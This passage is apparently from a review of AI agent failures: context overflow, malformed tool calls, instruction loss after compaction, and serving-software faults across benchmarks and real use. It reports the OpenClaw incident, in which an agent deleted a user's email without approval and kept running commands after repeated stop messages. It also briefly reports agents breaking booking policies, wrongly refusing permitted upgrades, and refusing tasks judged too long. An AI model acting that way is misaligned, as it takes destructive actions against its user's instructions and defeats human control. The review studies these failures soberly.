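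Some of their experiments also hit a limit that none of these codes covers. The team put up to 64 earlier successful trajectories into the prompt as examples, and in several settings the hardware ran out of memory. This differs from overflow, where the input exceeds the model's context window. The results tables show only "OOM" for these settings, so some of the longest inputs have no success rate.

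*WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) asked agents to collect facts from the web and arrange them in a single table. One task, listing every Taylor Swift concert over 15 years, requires 533 rows and 2,665 cells. The paper lists four basic failures: faulty tool calls, malformed tables, context overflow and refusals. Faulty tool calls were among the most common. The paper attributes overflow to wordy intermediate steps and unproductive loops. Some models refused a task on the grounds that the table was too long for one answer.

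A table that the grader cannot parse, or that has the wrong columns, scores zero. The effect of these format failures is hard to see in the success rate, because even the best system got only 5.1% of tables completely right. The results also omit some of the systems most prone to format failures. Wong and colleagues had planned to test "deep research" products, but these often returned a long report with several tables, which the grader could not process, so the team tested the ordinary browsing modes of commercial assistants instead.

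### SWE-Bench Pro and its two versions

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest overflow count, from tests of agents on changes to large software projects. The reference solutions average 107 lines across four files, so an agent may have to read a lot of code before writing any. The agents ran in the SWE-agent harness with a limit of 200 turns.

To label the failures, the team gave GPT-5 the last 20 turns of each unresolved run and a description of each category. GPT-5 wrote a paragraph of reasoning and then chose one label. The team used 20 turns because GPT-5's labels matched human labels better with 20 than with 10 or 40.

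Of Claude Sonnet 4's 699 labelled failures, 249 (35.6%) were context overflows. Another 17.0% were endless file-reading loops, and 26.8% fell under "other". For the remaining five models, overflow accounted for 0% to 7% of failures.

These figures come from the first version of the paper, from September 2025, and its text and table do not fully agree. According to the text, Qwen3 32B, a fairly small open model, had the highest share of failures from tool errors, at 42.0%. In the table, its share is 44.1% (349 of 792), and GPT-5's is much higher at 61.6% (446 of 724). Since GPT-5 also solved the most tasks (23.3%), a large share of tool errors is not a reliable sign of a weak model. GPT-5 may have been poorly suited to the harness's tool format. It also judged its own runs, which makes its labels harder to trust.

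A bigger problem is that all six models have more labels than they should, and the paper does not explain why. The judge was supposed to give one label to each unresolved task, and the public set has 731 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 17.6% of them, which leaves about 602, but the table contains 699 labels for it. Claude Opus 4.1 has 920 labels, more than the number of tasks in the set. If the extra labels come from repeated runs, the percentages could still be about right, but they don't show what share of tasks ended in overflow.

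A later version of the paper lists a limit of 50 turns and uses SWE-agent's default prompt. In that version, Claude Sonnet 4 solves 42.7% of the public tasks. The 35.6% figure comes from the earlier setup, where the model solved less than half that share and each run was allowed four times as many turns, making it more likely to fill its context window.

### Counts from 2026

*UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran tasks from seven existing benchmarks through a shared harness, with a limit of 20 steps per agent. A language model then classified the failed runs of four models from their outputs and logs. Faulty reasoning was the most common label for three of them. For the fourth, DeepSeek-V3.2, parsing failures were most common, at 37.8% of failed runs, and another 24.5% reached the step limit. GPT-5-mini reached the limit in 32.4% of its failed runs.

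Context overflow accounted for less than 5% of failures for every model, which is unsurprising with so few steps. On BrowseComp, a web-search benchmark, DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 19.7 steps and 340,300 input tokens per task. That is only about 17,000 tokens per request, so agents on these tasks normally reach the step limit long before they fill the context window.

Zhu and colleagues also give good evidence that many format failures depend on the harness. They reran AgentBench's database tasks, where format failures had been most common, and replaced the text-based action format with structured tool calls. GPT-3.5-Turbo's success rate rose from 36.7% to 63.3%. Based on the execution traces, the team attributes most of the gain to fewer parsing failures. However, DeepSeek-V3.2 did much worse with the shared harness on the retail tasks of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, falling from 81.1% to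 45.6%.

In *APEX-SWE*, Kottamasu, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on two kinds of software work: connecting several services ("integration") and finding the cause of a failure from logs and chat messages ("observability"). The agents ran in a simple loop with a one-hour time limit. The team reviewed a sample of runs using language models and extensive human oversight.

On the observability tasks, 38% of failure signals fell under "bad context handling". Ignoring warnings about truncated output accounted for 15 of those 38 percentage points, running unfiltered log queries for 14, and relying on a single source for 6, so most of the category was not context overflow.

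On one task, DeepSeek V3.2 sent a single broad query to the logs and got back 16,515 characters. It ignored a warning that the output was incomplete and edited files using the partial data. The run failed because of the missing information, while nearly all of the model's context window was still free. The output was only about 4,000 tokens long, less than 2% of the window. Claude Opus 4.5 began the same task with a similarly broad query, but narrowed it until the result shrank from 15,729 characters to 264 and showed the relevant error.

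Models also made faulty tool calls. Nearly half of DeepSeek V3.2's calls to view a file failed because the arguments had the wrong format, and more than a third of Grok 4's text replacements failed on the first attempt. Still, DeepSeek V3.2 solved 20.0% of the observability tasks, about as many as GPT-5.1 Codex (20.3%), so frequent failed calls do not necessarily lead to failed runs. On the integration tasks, 25% of Grok 4's failing runs contained malformed calls.

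In *WorldBench*, Ranaldi, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran nine models once on each of 1,600 tasks in seven languages. The tasks involve everyday work with spreadsheets, emails and calendars. The team records malformed actions per task, execution failures and runs that reach the step limit as separate measures. A single run can count towards several of these, so adding them up would overstate the number of failed runs. The team also checks that the agent has left unrelated files unchanged. The best model completed the task and met this condition in 49.2% of cases. The paper lists wrong final states, unwanted edits, step limits, malformed actions and execution errors among the causes of failure.

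The newest models in these 2026 studies include Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 Codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash. None of the studies covers GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so they do not show how often the leading models of late 2026 run out of context or break output formats.

The table collects the main figures. The SWE-Bench Pro percentages use the counts in the first version's table, and dashes mark missing figures.

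| Study | Model | Harness and limit | Window (tokens) | Percentage of | Overflow | Format or tool-call errors | Step limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Liu and colleagues, 2023 | 8 commercial models | AgentBench, turn limits | History cut to 3,500 | All runs | 3.0% | 6.0% (format) | 24.9% |
| Liu and colleagues, 2023 | 19 open models | AgentBench, turn limits | History cut to 3,500 | All runs | 0.0% | 10.4% (format) | 36.9% |
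| Deng and colleagues, 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | SWE-agent, 200 turns | – | Labelled failures | 35.6% | 5.2% (tools) | – |
| Deng and colleagues, 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | SWE-agent, 200 turns | – | Labelled failures | 7.0% | 18.2% (tools) | – |
| Deng and colleagues, 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | SWE-agent, 200 turns | – | Labelled failures | 7.0% | 38.9% (tools) | – |
| Deng and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-5 | SWE-agent, 200 turns | – | Labelled failures | 1.2% | 61.6% (tools) | – |
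| Deng and colleagues, 2025 | Qwen3 32B | SWE-agent, 200 turns | – | Labelled failures | 0.6% | 44.1% (tools) | – |
| Deng and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4o | SWE-agent, 200 turns | – | Labelled failures | 0.0% | 27.9% (tools) | – |
| Zhu and colleagues, 2026 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | UniACE, 20 steps | – | Failed runs | under 5% | 37.8% (parsing) | 24.5% |
| Zhu and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-5-mini | UniACE, 20 steps | – | Failed runs | under 5% | 12.9% (tools) | 32.4% |
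| Zhu and colleagues, 2026 | Gemini 3 Flash | UniACE, 20 steps | – | Failed runs | under 5% | 16.9% (parsing) | – |
| Zhu and colleagues, 2026 | Qwen3-235B | UniACE, 20 steps | – | Failed runs | under 5% | 13.6% (tools) | – |
| Kottamasu and colleagues, 2026 | 11 models, observability | APEX-SWE, one hour | 180,000 to 1 million | Failure signals | – | 16% (tools) | 12% |
| Kottamasu and colleagues, 2026 | Grok 4, integration | APEX-SWE, one hour | 256,000 | Failing runs | – | 25% (malformed calls) | – |
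| Kottamasu and colleagues, 2026 | DeepSeek V3.2, observability | APEX-SWE, one hour | 262,144 | File-view calls | – | nearly 50% | – |

### Why the figures do not form a trend

The percentages in the overflow column have different denominators, so they don't show that overflow rose in 2025 and fell again in 2026. The difference in denominators alone can reverse a comparison. For example, an agent might fail 50 of 100 runs, 5 of them through overflow, and a better model might fail only 10 of 100, 4 of them through overflow. Overflow would then have fallen from 5% to 4% of all runs but risen from 10% to 40% of failures.

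The categories also differ between papers. If a model calls the right tool but writes an argument in the wrong form, Liu and colleagues would count this as an invalid action, while Zhu and colleagues have a category for tool invocation errors. Kottamasu and colleagues place such errors under "execution failure" on integration tasks and, when they keep recurring, under "infrastructure failure" on observability tasks.

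The harness also determines which limit a long run reaches first. With a 200,000-token window, the refund agent has room for 40 steps. If the queue takes more steps than that, a harness that stops after 20 steps will record a step-limit failure, and one that stops after 50 will record an overflow. With a million-token window, the agent has room for 226 steps, so the 50-step harness would record step-limit failures again. The agent could behave identically in all three cases until the run stops.

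A low overflow count does not show that a model manages its context well, because a bad tool call can end a run before it fills the context window. This may be part of why Qwen3 32B has so few overflows in SWE-Bench Pro. If a developer fixed its tool calls, more of its runs would last long enough to fill the window, and its overflow count could rise even as the agent improved.

Errors by the judge matter most for rare categories. Deng and colleagues cite an earlier study in which automated labels agreed with human ones 87% of the time. Suppose a judge with this accuracy labels 700 failures, of which 14 are really overflows. It gets about 91 labels wrong. If ten of those are false overflows and it misses no real ones, the overflow count rises from 14 to 24. The harness can log overflows and step limits itself, so there is little reason to leave them to a judge.

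Even an accurate label may describe only the last thing that went wrong. In one APEX-SWE run, GPT-5.1 Codex had to write a report on completed issues. It bypassed the provided tools, which would have handled the login, and spent more than 60% of its 83 steps dealing with access errors and empty responses. It then delivered a report of "0 completed issues" and failed all six tests. A judge that saw only the end of the run might label this a wrong answer, and a harness with a 50-step limit would have recorded a step-limit failure. Neither label would identify the decision to bypass the tools, which was probably the main cause of the failure.

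Claude Sonnet 4's results are hard to interpret for the same reason. An agent that keeps opening files will eventually fill its context window, so some of the 249 overflows may have started as loops, which the judge labelled separately in 119 other runs. A larger window would help an agent that needed all those files, but an agent stuck in a loop would only fail later, after using more tokens. To tell these cases apart, someone would have to rerun the same tasks with a larger window, or with context management on and off, and see which runs succeed.

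## Reports from agents and services in real use

The benchmark counts have no category for an agent that keeps working after losing one of its instructions. In February 2026, a user described this kind of failure in an agent that had access to her email. Such reports can show that a failure happens in real use, and sometimes how it happens, but not how often, because nobody has counted the sessions that went well.

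### The OpenClaw inbox incident

Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, used an agent called OpenClaw to sort her email. The agent ran on a Mac mini, and she sent it instructions through a chat app on her phone. Willison (2026), a software developer, quoted two of her posts on his blog and described her screenshot of the chat.

By Yue's account, the agent had been working well on a small "toy" inbox. She then asked it to check her real inbox too and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent began deleting email.

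The screenshot shows Yue asking the agent at 6:00 PM what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands throughout. One command had a comment describing a "nuclear option" of trashing everything older than February 15 that wasn't on a keep list. Yue could not stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini.

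The posts and the screenshot are good evidence that the agent ran deletion commands without approval and continued after she told it to stop. Only her account supports the explanation that compaction removed her original instruction. That explanation is plausible, but an agent can also break a rule that is still in its context. The summary that replaced the history would help show which happened, but neither the posts nor the screenshot, as described, includes it.

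Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent failed to stop. Yue sent the messages telling it to stop after the deletions had begun, so the earlier summary cannot have removed them. Perhaps the harness held new messages back until a series of commands had finished, or perhaps the model received them and continued deleting. Keeping the original rule in context would not have fixed this. The harness needs a stop command that works whatever the model outputs.

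Some later accounts include claims that are not in Yue's posts. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, says the agent deleted hundreds of emails and ignored a safety rule. The OECD marks this text as AI-generated. Yue's two quoted posts give no number, and she says the agent had lost the rule before it acted. Researchers have since tested similar rules in the laboratory.

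### Which instructions real coding sessions lose

In a larger set of real sessions, summaries often omitted instructions like Yue's. For *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) sampled 44 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of transcripts in which people work with coding agents. Each session contained at least one compaction, and the researchers checked which of the user's constraints survived in the next summary.

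Claude Sonnet 5 did the labelling in three passes:

1. It read the conversation before the compaction and extracted every constraint that the user had stated and that still applied, with a quotation for each. This produced 269 constraints.
2. It read only the summary and the list of constraints, and judged whether an agent working from that summary would still know about each one. It could label a constraint as preserved, dropped or contradicted. The team counted the three contradicted constraints as dropped.
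3. It sorted the constraints by type, using categories that the researchers had drawn up after reading a sample.

Overall, 19% of the constraints were lost, or slightly more than one per session. The loss rate depended heavily on the type of constraint. The last two columns of the table show how often the agent later broke a constraint when that constraint came up again.

| Type of constraint | Example | Dropped from summary | Broken later, if dropped | Broken later, if kept |
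| --- | --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Feature requirement | Show a warning under a given condition | 6.2% | 0 of 0 | 10 of 45 |
| Process instruction | Pause for review between phases | 35.9% | 4 of 7 | 3 of 19 |
| Limit on scope | Don't touch a given file | 36.8% | 0 of 6 | 1 of 19 |
| All types | | 19% | 7 of 24 | 26 of 137 |

Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary focuses on what it needs to continue the task. A coding agent can also recover many feature requirements by rereading its own files, but an instruction to pause for review may exist only in the conversation. Yue's instruction was of this kind, which makes her explanation more plausible but doesn't confirm it. The refund agent's $200 approval limit could also be lost if it appeared only in a message, and would be safer in a system prompt that the harness keeps whole.

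The exact percentages depend on the judge. When GPT-5.6 Sol labelled the same constraints, it found a loss of 24.5%. The two models agreed on 239 of the 269 constraints, but they would often have agreed by chance because most constraints survived. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), was 0.68. GPT-5.6 Sol was stricter, counting 22 constraints as dropped that Claude Sonnet 5 had counted as preserved.

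Under both judges, feature requirements had the lowest loss, while process instructions and limits on scope had losses well above average. The order of those last two differed between the judges, so the difference between 35.9% and 36.8% is not meaningful. Both judges also worked from the same extracted list, so the second judge could not find constraints that the first pass missed.

The samples are also small: 14 of 39 process instructions were lost. If these were independent cases, the true rate could be between about 23% and 52%. The uncertainty is probably greater, because several constraints often come from the same session and are kept or lost together in the same summary. Even so, the gap between process instructions and feature requirements (6 of 96 lost) is too large to dismiss as noise.

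The harm from these losses is much less clear. Half of the dropped constraints never came up again. Of those that did, the agent broke 29%, compared with 19% of the constraints the summary had kept, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The figures for process instructions look worse, but they come from only seven dropped cases.

Of the 33 violations, 26 involved constraints that were still in the summary, so better summaries would have prevented at most seven, or about a fifth. This is a reason for caution about Yue's explanation, and about any report that concludes an instruction was lost because the agent broke it.

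The researchers selected sessions with a compaction, so the 19% is the rate per constraint when a compaction happens. It doesn't measure what share of all coding sessions lose an instruction. The sessions came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and another harness with a different summary prompt could do better or worse.

### When the serving software breaks a tool call

Format failures in real use can also come from the serving software, which runs the model and converts its raw output into messages for the harness. A fault in this software can make a usable tool call unusable, and it is easy to blame the model for the failure.

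Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) traced one such fault in detail in *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories*. They ran gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues. The model solved 42% of the issues, compared with the 62% OpenAI had reported.

The model writes in a format called Harmony, a single stream of tokens in which special markers separate its reasoning, its tool calls and its final answer. The harness expected a different format, Chat Completions, in which each tool call is a separate structured object. A widely available open-source server, vLLM, converted one into the other. The fault developed as follows:

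1. A marker appeared in the wrong place in the stream.
2. The server did not reject the malformed output. It passed on a tool call that looked normal but had empty arguments, or a name with the text of the marker stuck to it.
3. The harness rejected the call and added an error message to the history.
4. The model treated the error as its own mistake and changed its plan.

In one run, the model tried to read about 40 lines of a file, but a stray marker became part of the tool's name and the harness rejected it as invalid. The model treated this as a wrong tool name and tried again, but it put the second call in the part of the stream reserved for reasoning, so the call never ran. It then abandoned the read and searched for something else. Someone who saw only the trajectory might reasonably conclude that the model was bad at using tools.

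The damage also persisted, because the server turns the conversation's structured text back into tokens each time the harness resends it. Once a marker has leaked into a tool's name, it comes back as ordinary characters and no longer works as a marker. The server can normally reuse its earlier work on most of each request, but this mismatch made that reuse suddenly fall to zero in the middle of some gpt-oss runs, which gave the researchers their first clue.

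The fix made the server return an explicit error when it could not parse the output, so the harness requested a new sample before adding anything to the history. The success rate rose to 64.6%, slightly above OpenAI's figure. With a corrected build of vLLM, the parse errors disappeared, which is strong evidence that the server caused them. The model may also have contributed, because Gupta and colleagues attribute the stray markers to random sampling in one passage and to the server in another.

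This problem occurred on a benchmark, but it could have affected anyone running the same server with the same settings. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (2026) likewise names the mismatch between the two formats as a major reason others could not reproduce OpenAI's scores for the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Its harness avoids converting between them by reading and writing Harmony tokens directly.

Other faults leave even less evidence. According to *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026), some mismatches between a model and vLLM's settings produce a response with a success code and an empty list of tool calls, just as if the model had not tried to call a tool. The paper describes a short test that operators can run before deployment. It sends a request that should produce a tool call, checks the name and arguments, and then repeats the request with tool use required. Following official advice can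 also increase errors. The recommended template for one Mistral configuration raised the error rate from 2% to 42%.

*One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026), which evaluates financial models built by agents, reports that in runs with Kimi K2.6, a proxy between the model and the harness wrapped long arguments in an extra layer of JSON. Tools then received an empty command or no file path, even though the model had supplied both. A related fault crashed the software before it saved a transcript, leaving only a generic error. A study that counts failures from saved transcripts would miss such runs.

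### The same model on different hosts

A model with public weights can have very different tool-call error rates depending on which company hosts it. Moonshot AI began testing hosts of its Kimi models for this after complaints about tool calls. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends the same 4,000 requests to each host.

Schema accuracy is the share of tool calls that satisfy the schema. Trigger similarity measures whether a host calls a tool on the same requests as Moonshot's own service. If TP is the number of requests where both call a tool, FP the number where only the host does, and FN the number where only Moonshot's service does, then:

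trigger similarity = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The model's output varies from run to run, so even Moonshot's own service averages only 84% when compared with itself. Moonshot treats anything above 80% as acceptable. The table gives some of the results for Kimi K2-0905 from November 2025.

| Host | Tool calls | Valid calls | Schema accuracy | Trigger similarity |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Moonshot AI | 1,274 | 1,274 | 100% | reference |
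| Fireworks | 1,453 | 1,453 | 100% | 80% or more |
| vLLM | 1,325 | 1,007 | 76.0% | 80% or more |
| Together | 1,266 | 911 | 72.0% | 80% or more |
| Groq | 1,042 | 1,042 | 100% | 69.5% |
| Nebius | 644 | 544 | 84.5% | 50.6% |

Neither measure alone is enough to judge a host. Groq's calls were all valid, but Groq often differed from Moonshot's service in when it made one. Nebius had higher schema accuracy than Together but made far fewer valid calls. This is possible because schema accuracy doesn't count calls that a host should have made and didn't.

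vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* explains how such gaps can arise. A developer ran the verifier on vLLM and at first got only 218 valid tool calls, against almost 1,300 from Moonshot's service. There were three causes:

- vLLM left out a setting that adds the marker for the start of the assistant's turn. Without it, the model often continued the conversation as plain text.
- vLLM converted empty messages in the history into a small data structure, which the template then printed into the prompt as literal text.
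- The parser expected each call to have an identifier such as "functions.search:2". If the model wrote "search:2", the parser crashed and discarded a call that was otherwise valid.

Fixes to the model's template and settings raised the number of valid calls to 1,007, but recorded schema errors also rose, from 30 to 318. In the first test, most of the missing calls had ended as apparently normal text responses, so they were not counted as errors. An operator who watched only the share of invalid calls would have seen it rise from 12% to 24% and might have thought the fixes had made things worse.

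Many of the remaining errors were calls to tools that appeared in the history but were not available in the current request. Moonshot's service prevents these calls with constrained decoding, which vLLM did not yet apply in the same way. Part of the gap between hosts therefore comes from a missing safeguard rather than a damaged copy of the model.

Moonshot later expanded the project into the Kimi Vendor Verifier, which it released with Kimi K2.6. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that many of the odd benchmark scores users had reported came from wrong sampling settings. Further tests also found widespread differences between Moonshot's own service and other hosts' services. The new verifier has six parts, including a check of sampling settings, a test with long outputs and the earlier tool-call test.

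These are some of the best figures on format failures in hosted services, because every host gets the same requests and the total is public. However, Moonshot competes with the hosts it tests, and it measures trigger similarity against its own service. The 4,000 requests are a test set, so a company whose tools are simpler or more complex could see quite different error rates. The detailed results date from November 2025, and hosts may have fixed the problems since.

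### Good work in an unusable format

An agent can make valid tool calls and still produce output that the receiving software can't use. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests 14 combinations of a model and a commercial agent product on 94 tasks drawn from the work of seven companies, such as screening job applicants, choosing components and calculating dates for clinical trials. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, scored 64 out of 100.

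The researchers describe agents that produced reasonable analyses but scored poorly because later software could not use the format. This could happen in one of the recruitment tasks, where the agent has to choose six of 24 applicants and write their identifiers as a Python list in a particular file. An agent that picked the right people but presented them in a memo would probably fail.

Lu and colleagues don't report how often this failure occurred or give a worked example, so it's unclear how much it lowered the scores. The tasks come from real businesses, but the agents did them in isolated test environments, where a scoring program replaced the company's software. An employee might have copied six names out of a memo in a minute, but in a fully automated process the same memo could stop the work or go unnoticed.

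The same model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 64 in Claude Code but 53 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. This fits the other evidence that the surrounding software matters a lot, but the two products differ in many ways besides output format.

### What production logs reveal about error rates

The logs of a large service could show how often each failure happens. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, come closest to showing this. They analysed sampled request logs from late 2025 at AI Ping, a company that routes requests to many hosts of open-weight models. Several of the researchers work there, so they have access to the data and a commercial interest in showing that hosts differ.

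They found that hosts often report errors in misleading ways:

| Status code | What the response contained | How common |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 (success) | Nothing | Very high |
| 200 (success) | A description of an error | Very high |
| 400 (faulty request) | An error on the server's side | Relatively low |
| 500 (server error) | "Unknown error" | Very high |
| 503 (unavailable) | Nothing | Occasional |

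A harness that checks only the status code would treat the first two kinds of failure as successes. It might then pass an empty answer to the next step or add an error message to the history as if the model had written it.

The last column gives labels rather than rates. Li, He and colleagues withhold the number of requests behind them, partly to protect customers' data, so "very high" could mean one request in ten or one in a thousand. They publish some rates for slow responses, such as about 1.5% for DeepSeek-V3.2, but these don't measure format failures or context overflow. They also found that hosts offer different context windows for the same model, so an agent that stays well within the window on one host may overflow it on another. An engineer couldn't tell why from a log that records only the model's name.

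As with the benchmark counts, rates from even a complete log depend on the denominator. Suppose a service runs 10,000 sessions, 200 of them trigger compaction, and the agent loses a standing rule in 20 of those 200. That is 0.2% of all sessions but 10% of those with compaction. The operator can use the first figure to estimate total harm, and a user with an unusually large inbox can use the second to estimate their own risk. Yue could learn little about this risk from her earlier success on a toy inbox, because by her account the size of the real inbox triggered compaction.

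Small samples can also be falsely reassuring. If an operator sees no failures in n independent sessions, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). After 30 clean sessions with a compaction, the refund shop's agent could still be breaking a rule in one such session out of ten. The shop would need about 3,000 clean sessions to lower that limit to 0.1%, and someone would have to check each one for violations that produced no error message.

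## Experiments that lengthen the context or the instructions

The refund shop's logs might show that errors become more common late in a session, but not why, because several things change at once. By step 40, the context holds the details of seven finished, unrelated cases. Customers and managers have made requests on top of the procedure's rules, and the procedure is about 170,000 tokens back. Researchers try to vary three things separately: the number of instructions, the amount of irrelevant text, and the distance between an instruction and the point where the agent has to use it. Performance usually falls as any of these grows, often long before the context window is full, but few experiments change only one.

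### Hundreds of instructions at once

The IFScale test varies little besides the number of instructions. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (July 2025), Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues asked 20 models to write a business report that included up to 500 specified words, with each word counting as one instruction. When given 500 words to include, the best models included 68% of them.

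Kutomanov's *Instruction Capacity* (2026) reviews this research and describes three patterns of decline in the IFScale results. Reasoning models such as o3 were almost perfect up to a threshold and then got worse quickly. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined steadily, while GPT-4o lost most of its accuracy early. With 150 to 200 instructions, models missed words late in the list noticeably more often than early ones. At the highest instruction counts, errors were spread evenly across the list.

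*Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, a post from Arize, which sells monitoring software for agents, describes a May 2026 rerun of the original test with newer models. These models included all 500 required words, so Arize raised the number into the thousands. GPT-5.5 still included 99% of the words at 5,000, though its score dipped once, at 4,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to omit words at around 750, and Claude Opus 4.7 included only about half of 5,000.

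At very high instruction counts, some models failed in other ways. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole output budget on reasoning and was cut off after writing little or no report. GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway and said the request was impractical. Arize made only 92 calls to GPT-5.5 in total, so the exact thresholds are uncertain.

These scores are the share of instructions that a model followed, which can be high even when almost every answer breaks at least one. If a model included each required word 99% of the time and its errors were independent, only 0.7% of its reports would contain all 500 words.

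Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, measured how often five models followed every rule when given 10 to 160 rules for writing a short essay. Five rules were always present, including a word-count range, an exact number of paragraphs and an exact closing sentence. The others required or banned particular words. A program checked every answer.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
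| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 75% | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | 83% | 31% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 59% | 12% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 73% | 45% | 10% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 59% | 35% | 9% | 1% |

This decline is steeper than independent errors at a constant rate would produce. If Claude Sonnet 5 handled every ten rules as well as the first ten, it would follow all 40 about 77% of the time and all 80 about 60% of the time. The true gap between expected and actual results is probably larger, because the first ten rules include the five hardest. The models did about as badly at 80 rules when Eliav counted only the five fixed ones, so the extra rules made the fixed ones harder to follow. The cause may be a limit of the models or the task itself, since fitting dozens of required words into a short essay makes it harder to stay within the word count.

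Kutomanov avoids this problem by using rules that can't conflict. Each rule tells the model to replace one word with another in a meaningless text, and a program checks every replacement. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, made 95% of the replacements correctly with up to 37 or 38 rules, but only up to 18 or 19 at the highest density of replacements. This is the cleanest measurement of how many instructions a model can follow, but it covers only one old model.

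Including or replacing words is also much simpler than following a refund procedure, where most rules apply only under certain conditions. Kutomanov's review describes AgentIF, a test with long instructions from real agent applications. The best model fully followed fewer than 30% of these instructions, and models struggled most with complex conditions and tool descriptions. The 2026 gains on IFScale are therefore weak evidence that an agent can follow a procedure with hundreds of rules.

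### More irrelevant text

In a second experiment, Eliav kept the questions simple and lengthened the text. The models read a generated reference work about up to 8,780 star systems, guilds and creatures, then answered questions such as what a system's star is called. The entries were fictional, so the models couldn't know the answers from training. Recall stayed between 98% and 100% with texts of up to 64,000 tokens.

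Beyond that, the results depended on the model and the format, and no format was best for every model. At 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 38% of questions correctly when the text was plain, and 82% to 87% when it was prose, a table or a marked-up list. At 512,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 67% to 87% and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 93% to 100%.

The models declined to answer more often as the context grew, but they never invented a fact that was missing from the text. Claude Sonnet 5 declined to answer 15% of questions with a false premise at 2,000 tokens and 79% at 512,000. At 512,000 tokens, it also said it had too little information in three quarters of its wrong answers to ordinary questions about the marked-up list. A refund agent with this problem might ask a customer for an order number that is already in its context.

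Eliav also asked the models the same 20 questions at every length, so the longer texts did not come with harder questions. However, the answers were always in the first 2,000 tokens, so adding text also moved them further from the end.

Tests on programming tasks are harder to interpret. In *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing*, Raju, Ji and colleagues (2026) gave two small models 64,000 tokens of code, including every file they needed, and asked for a fix in a single response. Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B fixed 7% of the bugs and GPT-5-nano fixed none. Some patches named files that did not exist, and others had wrong line numbers in their headers, so they were format failures as well as reasoning failures.

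GPT-5-nano fixed 31% of bugs when it worked as an agent, usually with fewer than 30,000 tokens in total. But an agent can also run commands and correct its mistakes, so the difference doesn't show how much the long context hurt performance. Failed agent runs were longer than successful ones, but Raju and colleagues say they can't tell whether long contexts cause failures or hard bugs need longer runs.

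Irrelevant text may cause errors at much shorter lengths. In *Aegis*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) studied 142 failed runs by GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3, with a limit of 20,000 tokens per task. The agents had often collected the right information but then made a simple mistake with it, such as miscalculating the average duration of a set of customer cases. When the researchers gave the model only the information needed for the failed operation, it consistently performed the operation correctly.

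In the airline tasks, the models also broke rules that they applied correctly when they saw them in isolation. These violations accounted for 21% of GPT-4.1's failures and 50% of o3's. Some agents changed bookings that the policy barred them from changing, while others told customers that a permitted upgrade was forbidden.

This is fairly good evidence that the models had the ability but failed to use it in a crowded context. It doesn't show which part of the crowding caused the failures, because Song and colleagues removed irrelevant text, other instructions and distance together. They had also picked out the relevant facts for the model. They give no success rates for these retests, and some failures might have disappeared if the agent had tried again with the full context.

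### Distance between an instruction and its use

Repeating an instruction near the end of the context is a simple way to test the effect of distance, because it brings the instruction closer while the old text stays in place. Kutomanov describes a 2024 test of this kind, MMMT-IF, in which models answered questions about images over 20 turns while rules for the form of the answers accumulated. The models followed 81% of the rules in the first turn and 64% in the last. Repeating all the rules at the end of the input raised compliance by 22 percentage points on average, so much of the difficulty lay in finding the rules again. Repetition may also help by adding emphasis or putting scattered rules in one list.

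Distance matters differently when the agent needs a fact from an earlier task. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents*, split 56 web tasks into two parts, with the second depending on the first. An agent might find a cruise route on a company's website and later have to return to "that" route. The researchers inserted records of unrelated tasks between the two parts until the context reached between 25,000 and 150,000 tokens.

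Without the inserted records, o4-mini completed 46% of the tasks and GPT-4.1 completed 44%. At 150,000 tokens, o4-mini fell to 21% and GPT-4.1 to 3%. Most failing runs reached the step limit. Across all lengths, 43% of o4-mini's runs and 44% of GPT-4.1's ended in loops, with the agent repeating the same useless action. The prompt's advice on breaking out of loops rarely helped. Claude 3.7 and Llama 4 more often kept exploring the wrong pages until they ran out of steps.

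Agents took more steps as the context grew, but the mix of error types showed no clear trend with length. The study is therefore evidence that long histories cause more failures, and weaker evidence that they cause loops in particular.

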